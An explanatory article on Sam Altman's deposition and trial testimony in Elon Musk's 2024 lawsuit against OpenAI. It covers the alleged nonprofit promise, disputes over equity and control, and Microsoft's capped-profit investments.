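# Sam Altman's deposition and trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

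## The lawsuit, the deposition and what became public

Elon Musk filed *Musk v. Altman* in August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman; and Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime investor. Musk is also a founder of OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a charity with him and Altman as its first co-chairs. He donated about $38 million to the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, between 2016 and 2020.

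Altman has been chief executive of OpenAI since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023 after its board dismissed him. He testified twice in the case, first in a 2025 deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial, and then before a jury in Oakland, California, on 12 May 2026. Six days later the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Altman's trial testimony was given in open court, but only a few passages of the deposition have become public, and press accounts sometimes confuse the two.

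### The two positions

Musk says that Altman and Brockman took his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. He alleges that Altman "stole a charity", as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. His main legal claim is breach of a charitable trust, which is property that its holders must use for the charitable purpose for which it was given. He says he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, so that anyone could use its technology. He also says the founders kept reassuring him about the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018 while they secretly planned a for-profit company. They announced one in 2019, and Microsoft put more than $13 billion into it over the next five years. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026)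 put the value of the suit at $150 billion. In April 2026 Musk asked that any damages go to the OpenAI nonprofit and that Altman lose his seat on its board.

OpenAI says that nobody made Musk such a promise and that he sued a competitor he had failed to control. In its 17 October 2025 motion to end the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's money carried no conditions beyond the general purposes of any charitable gift. Its lawyers added that Musk was not strictly the donor, because his money had reached OpenAI through YC.org, a sponsor that took in gifts until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, where donors give up ownership of the money but can still recommend grants. The motion described the suit as the work of a "frustrated commercial competitor" who wanted to hold back the company ahead of him. Musk left OpenAI's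 board in February 2018 and founded its rival xAI in 2023. OpenAI rejected his 2025 offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Altman testified at trial that Musk had insisted in 2017 on complete control of a proposed for-profit subsidiary, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported.

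The evidence on whether Altman made Musk a promise years before xAI existed is emails, private notes and what the founders said under oath. Rivalry may well explain why Musk sued, but it has no bearing on whether Altman made such a promise.

### The deposition and its public pages

At a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath with no judge or jury present, and a court reporter records every word. Each side learns what the witness will say, and if he answers differently at trial, a lawyer can confront him with the transcript. This is a form of impeachment, which means using a witness's earlier statements or other evidence to cast doubt on his testimony. Because Altman was a defendant, the federal rules allowed the opposing side to use his deposition at trial for any purpose, not only impeachment.

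Lawyers do not normally file the whole deposition transcript with the court. Pages enter the public record when one side attaches them to a motion or reads them aloud at trial, though attached pages can stay under seal. In the public copy of OpenAI's October 2025 motion, for example, several sentences start to describe what Musk said at his deposition, but the rest of each sentence is blank.

Pages from Altman's deposition became public with the filings on that motion. The technology journalist Alex Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that thousands of pages of evidence were released in early January 2026, including "partial 2025 depositions" of most of the main figures. Besides Altman, these included Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors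 behind Altman's 2023 removal. The Verge, a technology news site, republished Heath's piece as *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, which quotes several of Altman's answers word for word.

These extracts date Altman's deposition only to 2025 and identify the questioner only as "Q". One question suggests that it took place in the second half of the year, because the lawyer asked whether OpenAI was "currently" worth at least $500 billion, and buyers of its shares did not value it that highly until then. The extracts don't give the deposition's length, so it is unknown whether it kept to the federal limit of one day of seven hours, which applies unless the judge or the parties agree to something else. By contrast, the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a reader posted on the forum LessWrong, is dated 1 October 2025 and names the questioner as Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers.

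The known public passages of Altman's deposition cover six subjects.

| Subject of Altman's answer | How it became public |
|---|---|
| Why he wanted to join OpenAI | Court papers unsealed in January 2026; extract in Heath |
| Musk's involvement in the early days | Court papers unsealed in January 2026; extract in Heath |
| The share of his time he spent recruiting | Court papers unsealed in January 2026; extract in Heath |
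| His investments in start-ups that do business with OpenAI, or may | Court papers unsealed in January 2026; extract in Heath |
| Whether OpenAI is worth $500 billion | Court papers unsealed in January 2026; extract in Heath |
| Whether Musk tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, his car company | Molo's questioning at trial, May 2026; live report for The Verge |

Musk's deposition ran to at least 286 pages, judging by the page numbers Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited in her ruling of 15 January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). If Altman's was about as long, the public has seen very little of it. In the same ruling, the judge granted the parties' joint request to keep material sealed, and said she would reconsider if they used the same documents as trial exhibits. She cited the depositions of Musk, Brockman, Nadella and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's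 family office, but not Altman's. Her account of Altman's part relies on his emails and other documents from the time.

Three of the published answers concern OpenAI's beginnings. Explaining in his deposition why he had wanted to join, Altman called himself "a sci-fi nerd" and said he had thought the technology would be "one of the coolest things that humanity could ever build", as well as one of the most helpful. In that answer he did not say what legal form he thought OpenAI should take, which is what Musk's case depends on.

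Asked about Musk's involvement in the early days, Altman answered, "I mean, he played a lot of video games." Press accounts have often repeated the line, but it is weak evidence because Heath printed it without the exact question or what followed. Financial records in the case show that Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017 and paid OpenAI's office rent until September 2020. In an earlier email to Musk, sent in February 2023 and quoted by Heath from the same evidence, Altman wrote that he did not think OpenAI "would have happened without you".

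Altman also estimated in the deposition that he had always spent "about a quarter of my time recruiting for OpenAI". This bears on a side issue in the lawsuit, the status of Musk's time, reputation and professional network. Musk counted them among his contributions, and OpenAI replied that such things, however valuable, are not property that anyone can hold in trust.

The Tesla passage came out in a rougher exchange. Elizabeth Lopatto, covering the trial for The Verge, reported that Molo accused Altman of lying to the jury, earlier in his testimony, about Musk's wish to put OpenAI inside Tesla. Molo turned to the deposition, in which Altman had said he was not sure one way or the other. Altman asked to scroll to the top of the deposition for context, and Molo said no. Impeachment ordinarily works this way, but it is a reason for caution with every extract in the table, because a lawyer or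 journalist chose where each one starts and stops. The rules do let the other side add other parts of the transcript that in fairness belong with the passage.

The court file also contains a sworn written declaration by Altman, separate from his deposition and trial testimony. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous online summary of the filings, dates the declaration to 2025 and says it concerns OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. According to that summary, Altman denied requiring investors to stay out of xAI but acknowledged that OpenAI had told some of them they would lose access to its confidential information if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors.

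### From the first complaint to the verdict

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that suit on 11 June, a day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court in August. The new suit grew to 26 claims against OpenAI and its co-defendants. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them early on, including breach of an express contract and racketeering, and in April 2025 she divided the case into two phases. The first phase covered Musk's donations and OpenAI's move to a for-profit company. That October, ordered to choose between two claims, Musk dropped his claim that he and the founders had an implied contract and kept his claim of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense.

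On 17 October, OpenAI moved for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without a trial because no important fact is in real dispute. The motion covered the four claims then left against OpenAI in the first phase: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (misleading someone to whom one owes a special duty) and unjust enrichment. Gonzalez Rogers denied it on all four. The law required her to read the evidence at this stage in the light most favourable to Musk, so her ruling meant only that a jury could reasonably side with him. She did decide, as a matter of law, that Musk could sue even though his money had passed through intermediaries, because he had advised them to give it to OpenAI and they had done so. She also let one claim against Microsoft proceed, which alleged that it had knowingly helped the other defendants breach their duties.

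This order already dealt with the question that later decided the case, which was whether Musk had sued within the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. For fraud in California, the deadline is three years from when the victim discovered the facts or should have. Musk sued in August 2024, so his fraud claim was too late if he knew or should have known the facts before August 2021. The period for unjust enrichment was two years, so the cut-off for that claim was August 2022.

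OpenAI argued that Musk knew enough long before either date. He had testified in his deposition that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and Altman had sent him papers about the for-profit company in 2018 and 2019. Musk answered that the change was gradual, that OpenAI's disclosures lacked detail, and that he understood the extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. Judge Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman had told him how high the limit on investors' profits was, which supported Musk's account. But Musk had written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which is hard to reconcile with his claim about 2023. The judge left the matter to the jury, as she had said she would at a hearing on 7 January, which New India Abroad covered in *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion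 can head to trial*.

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. Musk testified over three days and Altman for about four hours, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). By the end, the case against OpenAI was narrower than the one the judge had cleared for trial in January. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and no longer includes fraud or constructive fraud. This matters when reading the result as a judgment on Altman, because fraud was the claim that required proof of a knowingly false statement.

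The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge could accept or reject their verdict. On 18 May they deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft.

The finding that Musk sued too late depended on what he knew, or should have known, and when, so his credibility mattered more to the verdict than Altman's. The jurors could reach it whether or not they believed Altman, and without agreeing about him. They did not have to decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether anyone broke it. Heath quoted Gonzalez Rogers as saying before the trial that part of the case was about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify", and Musk's lawyers spent much of their time with Altman attacking his honesty.

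The verdict did not cover the second phase of the case. According to the text at FindLaw, nine of the plaintiffs' claims remained in that phase in January 2026, most of them under federal and California competition law, with others for unfair competition and false advertising. xAI is a plaintiff alongside Musk in this phase, and OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects. Appeals from this court go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. To appeal a decision on only some of the claims in a suit, the losing party usually has to wait for the other claims to end or ask the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the part already decided.

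## Whether Altman promised Musk a permanent nonprofit

Musk relies on emails, on what he says the other founders told him, and on Brockman's private notes, not on a signed agreement. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted, so it never decided whether this evidence amounts to a promise.

### The case for a promise

In June 2015, Altman emailed Musk a plan for the lab in which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all." The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes this exchange among the trial exhibits. In November, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a charity under the US tax code. OpenAI's founding papers that December stated that it was not "organized for the private gain of any person". Musk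 then gave about $25 million in donations and another $12.7 million in office rent.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. They spent August and September arguing over a for-profit company. On 20 September Musk emailed the others, telling them to either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He wrote that he would stop funding it until they made a "firm commitment to stay", since otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He also told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board, that he was happy to keep the nonprofit and continue supporting it. Brockman sent Musk a similar message through her.

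Brockman's notes, which Musk calls a diary, make these assurances look less honest. In September Brockman had asked himself, "what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp, or benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He expected Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

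At the January 2026 hearing, Judge Gonzalez Rogers saw "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about the nonprofit, as Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters. In California, a person who makes a promise without intending to keep it can be liable for fraud, and she thought a jury could infer from Brockman's notes that he meant to deceive Musk. On the charitable trust, she pointed to Musk's deposition, in which he said he had attached two terms to his gifts. She also held that a donor can create a trust without adding conditions beyond the charity's own purpose. For example, a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust even if the hospital does such research anyway.

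The judge had been more doubtful earlier in the case, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the emails "highly suggestive" but the existence of a trust a "toss-up". AI Law Wiki reports that Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection. Brockman's notes mattered most to those claims.

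The notes are also much better evidence against Brockman than against Altman. Brockman wrote them, and he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp" after a conversation with Sutskever. In September, Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in both men and planned to take ten days away from OpenAI to think about working with them. Altman may have been sincere about the nonprofit in September even if Brockman was not in November.

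Musk's own wording also complicates the claim that Altman promised a permanent nonprofit. Musk asked the others to commit to *stay*, and worried that they would use his money to create a start-up. Neither his email nor Altman's reply mentions how long OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit, or whether it could ever own a company. The enthusiasm Altman expressed could have been sincere but temporary. But Musk had just made his money conditional on a commitment, so Altman could expect him to take the reply as one.

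Even if Altman's email was a promise, Musk could have relied on it for only about a quarter of what he gave, because his large gifts had stopped before Altman sent it. In August 2017 Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, wrote that he had held back the usual quarterly donation, and Musk told him to keep holding it. Musk's later payments were mostly rent, including just under $10 million after he left the board. For the rest of what he gave, he needs a promise from 2015 or 2016, and the emails from those years describe a nonprofit without ruling out later changes to it.

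### Altman's answer

Altman told the jury that he had made no commitments to Musk about OpenAI's corporate structure, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. He also said that none of the other founders had promised to rule out a future for-profit subsidiary (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Two other witnesses helped Altman. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that there was never a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Sutskever had a reason to favour the company, because he put his own stake in it at about $7 billion. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, did not recall Musk attaching special conditions to his donations, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Teller's past work for Musk makes his evidence more useful to OpenAI, but failing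 to recall a condition is weaker than denying that there was one.

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Altman also testified he was *still* enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, because OpenAI's nonprofit was now one of the largest in the world. This gives the 2017 phrase a new meaning. Musk had offered the founders a choice between leaving to do something else and continuing as a nonprofit, and neither option involved a charity holding shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

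Altman is on firmer ground about Musk's attitude to profit. He denied that Musk had opposed a for-profit company and said, "Quite the opposite," according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk's messages bear him out:

- In November 2015 Musk wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary company.
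- In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".
- In September 2017 he texted Zilis and others, "We should get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp".

Musk did not deny this on the stand. He testified that he had no problem with a for-profit subsidiary that served the nonprofit, but objected that it had become the "main event", Piedmont Exedra reported. By that account, creating a for-profit arm did not itself break a promise. Musk has to show that Altman promised to keep the arm subordinate, and the published 2017 emails contain no such promise.

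Musk's claim that OpenAI also had to be open source has a similar weakness. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup."

### Equity and control

Altman testified that Musk initially demanded 90% of the equity in the proposed company. The demand later softened, he said, "but it always was a majority". Musk said he had proposed an initial majority that new investors would dilute over time, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Musk testified that he wanted control at first to make sure things were going in the right direction, and that he expected to appoint four of 12 directors after a year or two.

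The exhibits support part of each account. Brockman and Sutskever drew up a proposal, shown in a table from September 2017, that gave Musk 51.2% of the shares, Altman and themselves 11.01% each, and employees the rest. The 90% figure does not appear in The Verge's descriptions of the exhibits released on 29 and 30 April. On dilution, Musk wrote at the time that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

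Altman did not believe that Musk's control would be temporary. He told the jury that Musk refused to put the temporary arrangement in a contract (Bloomberg Government). He also said that, in his experience of start-ups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, *'Are you completely trustworthy?'*). The best written support for Altman on this point is a summary that Zilis sent Musk in August 2017 of her meeting with Brockman and Sutskever, who wanted an "ironclad" agreement to end any one person's control after two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start a company.

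Altman testified that he was "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demands, and he may well have been, but his own objections are harder to find in writing than Brockman's and Sutskever's. Those two wrote the September email warning Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they told Altman they did not understand "why the CEO title is so important to you". Molo used this at trial to suggest that Altman had been "fixated" on becoming chief executive. Asked about a line in the email on his political goals, Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

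In the most widely reported part of his testimony, Altman recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman said Musk's answer was "something like" he had not thought about it a ton, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, reported Altman as saying Musk suggested that control "should pass to my children".

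The hedges matter because Altman was paraphrasing, from nearly nine years earlier, an offhand reply to a question Musk had apparently not considered. The reply is fair evidence that Musk had no plan for giving up control, but it does little to show that he planned a dynasty. Musk had finished testifying on 30 April and was not in court to hear the story, and the press reports of Altman's testimony include no response from him.

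### What Musk gave and what he withheld

Altman testified that Musk supplied only 28% of the nonprofit's funding between 2015 and 2020. Musk gave $38 million, which implies total funding of about $136 million. The percentage is low partly because the period includes three years in which Musk paid little besides rent. In August 2017 Birchall put Musk's gifts at $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of about $13 million and $33 million for those years. The 2016 gifts exceed that year's revenue, possibly because some money went through an intermediary, but the figures suggest that Musk provided around two-thirds of OpenAI's income in its first two full years.

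Altman also said Musk had failed to honour a $1 billion pledge. Musk acknowledged giving far less, but testified that he had also recruited much of the engineering talent and taught Altman and Brockman how to build a company. He said that without him "there is no OpenAI".

The exhibits contain a smaller and more specific commitment. In emails that began in February 2016, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, and Altman was to give $10 million a year. Musk fell well short of that $60 million too. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million when OpenAI started and later gave employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that", so it is unclear whether he met his share.

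When his own lawyer questioned him again on redirect, Altman said of Musk's departure in 2018, "We were, kind of, left for dead," according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Earlier he had described "running the org on a shoestring" after Musk's quarterly donations stopped, and said OpenAI had raised just under $50 million of the $100 million it wanted in 2018. Musk had told the jury that, as far as he knew, OpenAI could still cover every critical expense after he ended his donations, according to The Verge's live coverage. Both accounts can be true, since an organisation can pay its bills and still be unable to afford the computers it needs. But "left for dead" is an exaggeration, because Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent.

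The two men also disagreed about why Musk left. Musk cited problems at SpaceX and at Tesla, which he said was close to bankruptcy. Altman said Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI, and an email Musk sent in November 2018 supports that account. Musk told the video game executive Gabe Newell that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and had decided to try to counter Google through Tesla instead.

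### The Tesla impeachment

Molo used Altman's deposition to challenge his testimony about Tesla. Under questioning by William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, Altman had told the jury that Musk eventually tried, repeatedly, to make OpenAI part of Tesla, and that the plan would not have fitted OpenAI's mission. Molo pointed out that Altman had been unsure in his deposition. Altman's only reported reply was to ask for context.

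Lopatto saw a juror smile and expected Savitt to return to the passage on redirect. The Daily Journal's account of the redirect includes Savitt's questions about Musk's departure and wish for control but does not mention Tesla. Lopatto paraphrased the deposition answer, so it is unclear what Altman had been unsure about. He may have doubted that Musk made any such proposal, or only that Musk wanted a full merger.

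In a January 2018 email, Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, then wrote to Musk that the most promising option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, told them Karpathy was right, and called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". Judge Gonzalez Rogers later attributed the "cash cow" proposal to Musk in her account of the 2017 talks, available on FindLaw, but the phrase was Karpathy's and dates from early 2018.

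Robertson (2026) reported that Savitt confronted Musk with a deposition in which Musk said he had discussed merging Tesla and OpenAI. According to JBizNews, Zilis testified that Musk had offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board as part of a proposed merger. JBizNews is a small outlet, and it gets the year of Musk's later takeover offer wrong.

Molo therefore damaged Altman's reliability more than his story. Musk did support joining OpenAI to Tesla, though the published emails document one such push rather than repeated attempts. Altman's uncertainty in 2025 may have been innocent, because Musk sent the Karpathy email to Sutskever and Brockman but not to him. But OpenAI's lawyers relied on that email in their October 2025 motion, so Altman's side knew about it. Molo could fairly ask why Altman had become more certain about a point that helped him, even if it was true.

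### The 2025 takeover offer

OpenAI used Musk's later conduct to argue that he had wanted control all along. On 30 April Savitt asked Musk about the offer he and several for-profit investors had made on 10 February 2025 to buy OpenAI's assets. According to The Mendocino Voice, Savitt was implying that Musk would have run them as a business and not as a charity. Savitt also asked why, if nonprofit ownership mattered so much, Musk had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI. "I did," Musk replied. "I created OpenAI."

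Musk's lawyers had raised the offer themselves while questioning Birchall. With the jury out of the room, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked Birchall where the $97.4 billion figure came from. According to AIChief's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, he said it came from the legal team, not from Musk, and called the offer strictly a business deal. The judge then said she would strike his testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it, Swift (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex.

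Altman went further than his lawyer, saying of the charity, "Mr. Musk did try to kill it, I guess twice." The judge struck that remark too. Musk's offer to buy the charity's assets with investors who expected a profit weakens his claim to be acting only for the charity. It is much weaker evidence of what he wanted in 2017 and has no bearing on what Altman had told him by then.

### Documents and memory

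Musk's emails and texts show that he accepted a for-profit company in 2017, wanted initial control of it and later favoured a tie to Tesla. They also show that he said at the time that his control would be temporary. Altman acknowledged that Musk said this but did not believe him. Altman's recollection is the only published source for the 90% demand and the remark about Musk's children, although Brockman and Sutskever took part in those talks and could have confirmed or denied both.

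Musk's emails show that he wanted a charity, but his claim that he donated on condition that it remain one rests mainly on what he recalled in his deposition. Altman's intentions are just as hard to check, because no notes of his from 2017 comparable to Brockman's have been published. The closest thing to a written promise is Altman's email of 21 September, which assured Musk that he still favoured a nonprofit but did not say for how long.

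## Whether the for-profit company and the Microsoft deals served the mission

OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019, about a year after Musk left OpenAI's board. Unlike a charity, OpenAI LP could offer investors a share of its profits, up to a limit. Altman told the jury in 2026 that only a for-profit company could have raised the money OpenAI needed. Musk's lawyers argued that the company took over the charity's work and left most of the gains to Microsoft and other investors.

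### How the cap worked

Investors in OpenAI LP had a claim on its profits until they had received a set multiple of their investment. Profits beyond that went to the nonprofit. Fortune (2025) explained that investors had no vote on how OpenAI was managed because control stayed with the nonprofit's board.

Microsoft made three large investments on these terms. The amounts and ceilings in the table come from Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw. The multiples come from a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quoted, and they match the judge's figures.

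| Date | Invested | Multiple | Ceiling on Microsoft's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | about 7 | $92 billion |

The technology news site GeekWire reported that Molo showed Nadella at trial a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave its board the same $92 billion total. The ceiling was also due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. In the judge's account, the increase applied to the $60 billion from the 2023 deal. On that basis, four increases would bring Microsoft's total to about $156 billion. Molo applied the increase to the whole $92 billion and said the total would more than double in less than four years, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership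 With OpenAI*.

The judge wrote that the nonprofit shared in profits only after the company reached its overall cap. The judge put that cap "north of $250 billion", relying on the deposition of a witness who testified on OpenAI's behalf. Musk's lawyers described the 2023 terms a little differently in their filing, saying that Microsoft took 49% of profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had received $261 billion. Some of that money may have been meant for OpenAI's staff, since Ithildin lists a $150 billion ceiling for the company through which employees held their interests.

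If the lawyers' figures are right, and leaving aside the annual increases, the nonprofit would have received $2 billion of the first $100 billion in profits, but $739 billion of the first $1 trillion. The cap therefore favoured the charity only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. In July 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to documents GeekWire reviewed. She added that it was "Sam's call on his cap".

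Altman seems to have thought such profits were possible. Musk's lawyers wrote that in November 2018 Altman told Microsoft about a $500 billion cap and said that anything above it would go directly to the charity. That statement predates his testimony. The known public passages of his deposition don't mention the cap, Microsoft or the nonprofit's control, so his sworn account of all three comes from the trial.

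### Altman's defence

Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said the need arose in 2017, when OpenAI's software beat top players at the video game Dota 2 and the founders concluded that further progress depended on far more computing power.

The sums support Altman's position. In its tax filings, OpenAI reported about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. Microsoft's first investment was more than seven times that. Altman told the jury that OpenAI had raised about $175 billion.

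Molo suggested that philanthropy could have provided the money. "You know that Stanford raised $3 billion, right?" he asked, as Piedmont Exedra reported. The comparison is reasonable for the early years, because Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 also totaled $3 billion. But Stanford could ask generations of wealthy graduates, and OpenAI had missed a $100 million fundraising target in 2018. No charity has raised anything close to $175 billion for research.

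Altman answered Molo by pointing to the nonprofit's stake in the company, which he valued at more than $200 billion. Reporters in the room recorded his next words differently. Piedmont Exedra quoted him as saying, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit." The Daily Journal reported that he said he could not have taken "any actions to get much more than $200 billion" into one. The first version is hard to dispute, but in the second he claims that no other deal would have left the charity much better off. To test that claim, the jury would have needed to know what other deals OpenAI could have made.

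The nonprofit's stake is also in shares, not cash. Molo asked why the nonprofit had no full-time employees until very recently. Altman replied that its equity could not easily be sold and that until then it "didn't have access to assets and the ability to make grants". Nadella had testified the day before that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and no grants, research or open-source technology from it. Altman said the nonprofit now had programmes on Alzheimer's disease and on protecting people as AI advances.

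His explanation accounts for the missing grants better than the missing staff and research. The charity once had both.

### What moved to the company

The judge wrote that after setting up OpenAI LP, OpenAI transferred to it all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" the intellectual property they had developed there. She found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer. The transfer made commercial sense, because investors were unlikely to fund the company without the researchers. But it left the nonprofit with little besides its authority over the company and a claim on profits far in the future.

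OpenAI also changed its founding certificate. The 2015 version committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The April 2020 version replaced "open source" with "distribute", a word that also covers selling access to a closed model.

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who specialises in nonprofits, as an expert witness. On cross-examination, an OpenAI lawyer said Columbia takes in about $2 billion from hospital operations and more than $1 billion in tuition, and asked whether this meant it was neglecting education and research, Lopatto and Field reported. Charities can run large businesses, but OpenAI owed the first $261 billion of its profits to others, which a university would not normally do.

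Microsoft's rights grew with each deal. In 2019 it received an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise a single model, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year. The 2021 terms covered any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, and the 2023 terms covered all its intellectual property, according to Musk's lawyers. Both excluded AGI. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported Nadella's testimony that OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology throughout, and that Microsoft had also supplied custom-built supercomputers.

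Whether Microsoft also gained control is less clear. Under an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure, needed the approval of investors who had supplied most of the money, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of it. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, acknowledged at trial that the company held effective approval rights over major transactions and had at one point supplied 98% of the capital. He said it had never refused a request, according to GeekWire. Microsoft could block a restructuring, but it had no seat on the board and could not order a restructuring or choose OpenAI's management.

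Altman's own messages are stronger evidence that Microsoft's money affected OpenAI's priorities. In February 2021 he told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, testified in her deposition that Altman told her a $100 million revenue target mattered for Microsoft's continued investment. These statements fit poorly with OpenAI's promise to put its mission ahead of investors' returns, although a chief executive seeking investment can be expected to make them. Altman's defence was that OpenAI could not do its research without the money.

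Nadella defended Microsoft's return as payment for risk. When Molo brought up the $92 billion, Nadella replied that the figure could as easily have been zero or negative. He said Microsoft had limited computing power and could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI.

### Kevin Scott's email and the 2022 plan

Musk's lawyers used two documents to argue that the people involved knew they were abandoning the charity's purpose. The first is a March 2018 email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote after Altman had described a planned commercial venture. Scott wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans" and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

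Scott testified that he was asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue the venture at all, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. He later learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company and joining the nonprofit's board. This explanation doesn't fit the email very well, since Scott wrote of "donors" and of what they would have wanted "ideologically". But Hoffman's investment shows that at least one large donor accepted the plan. The judge relied on the email in letting the claim against Microsoft go to trial because it is evidence of how the venture looked to Microsoft, but it is not evidence of what Altman had told Musk.

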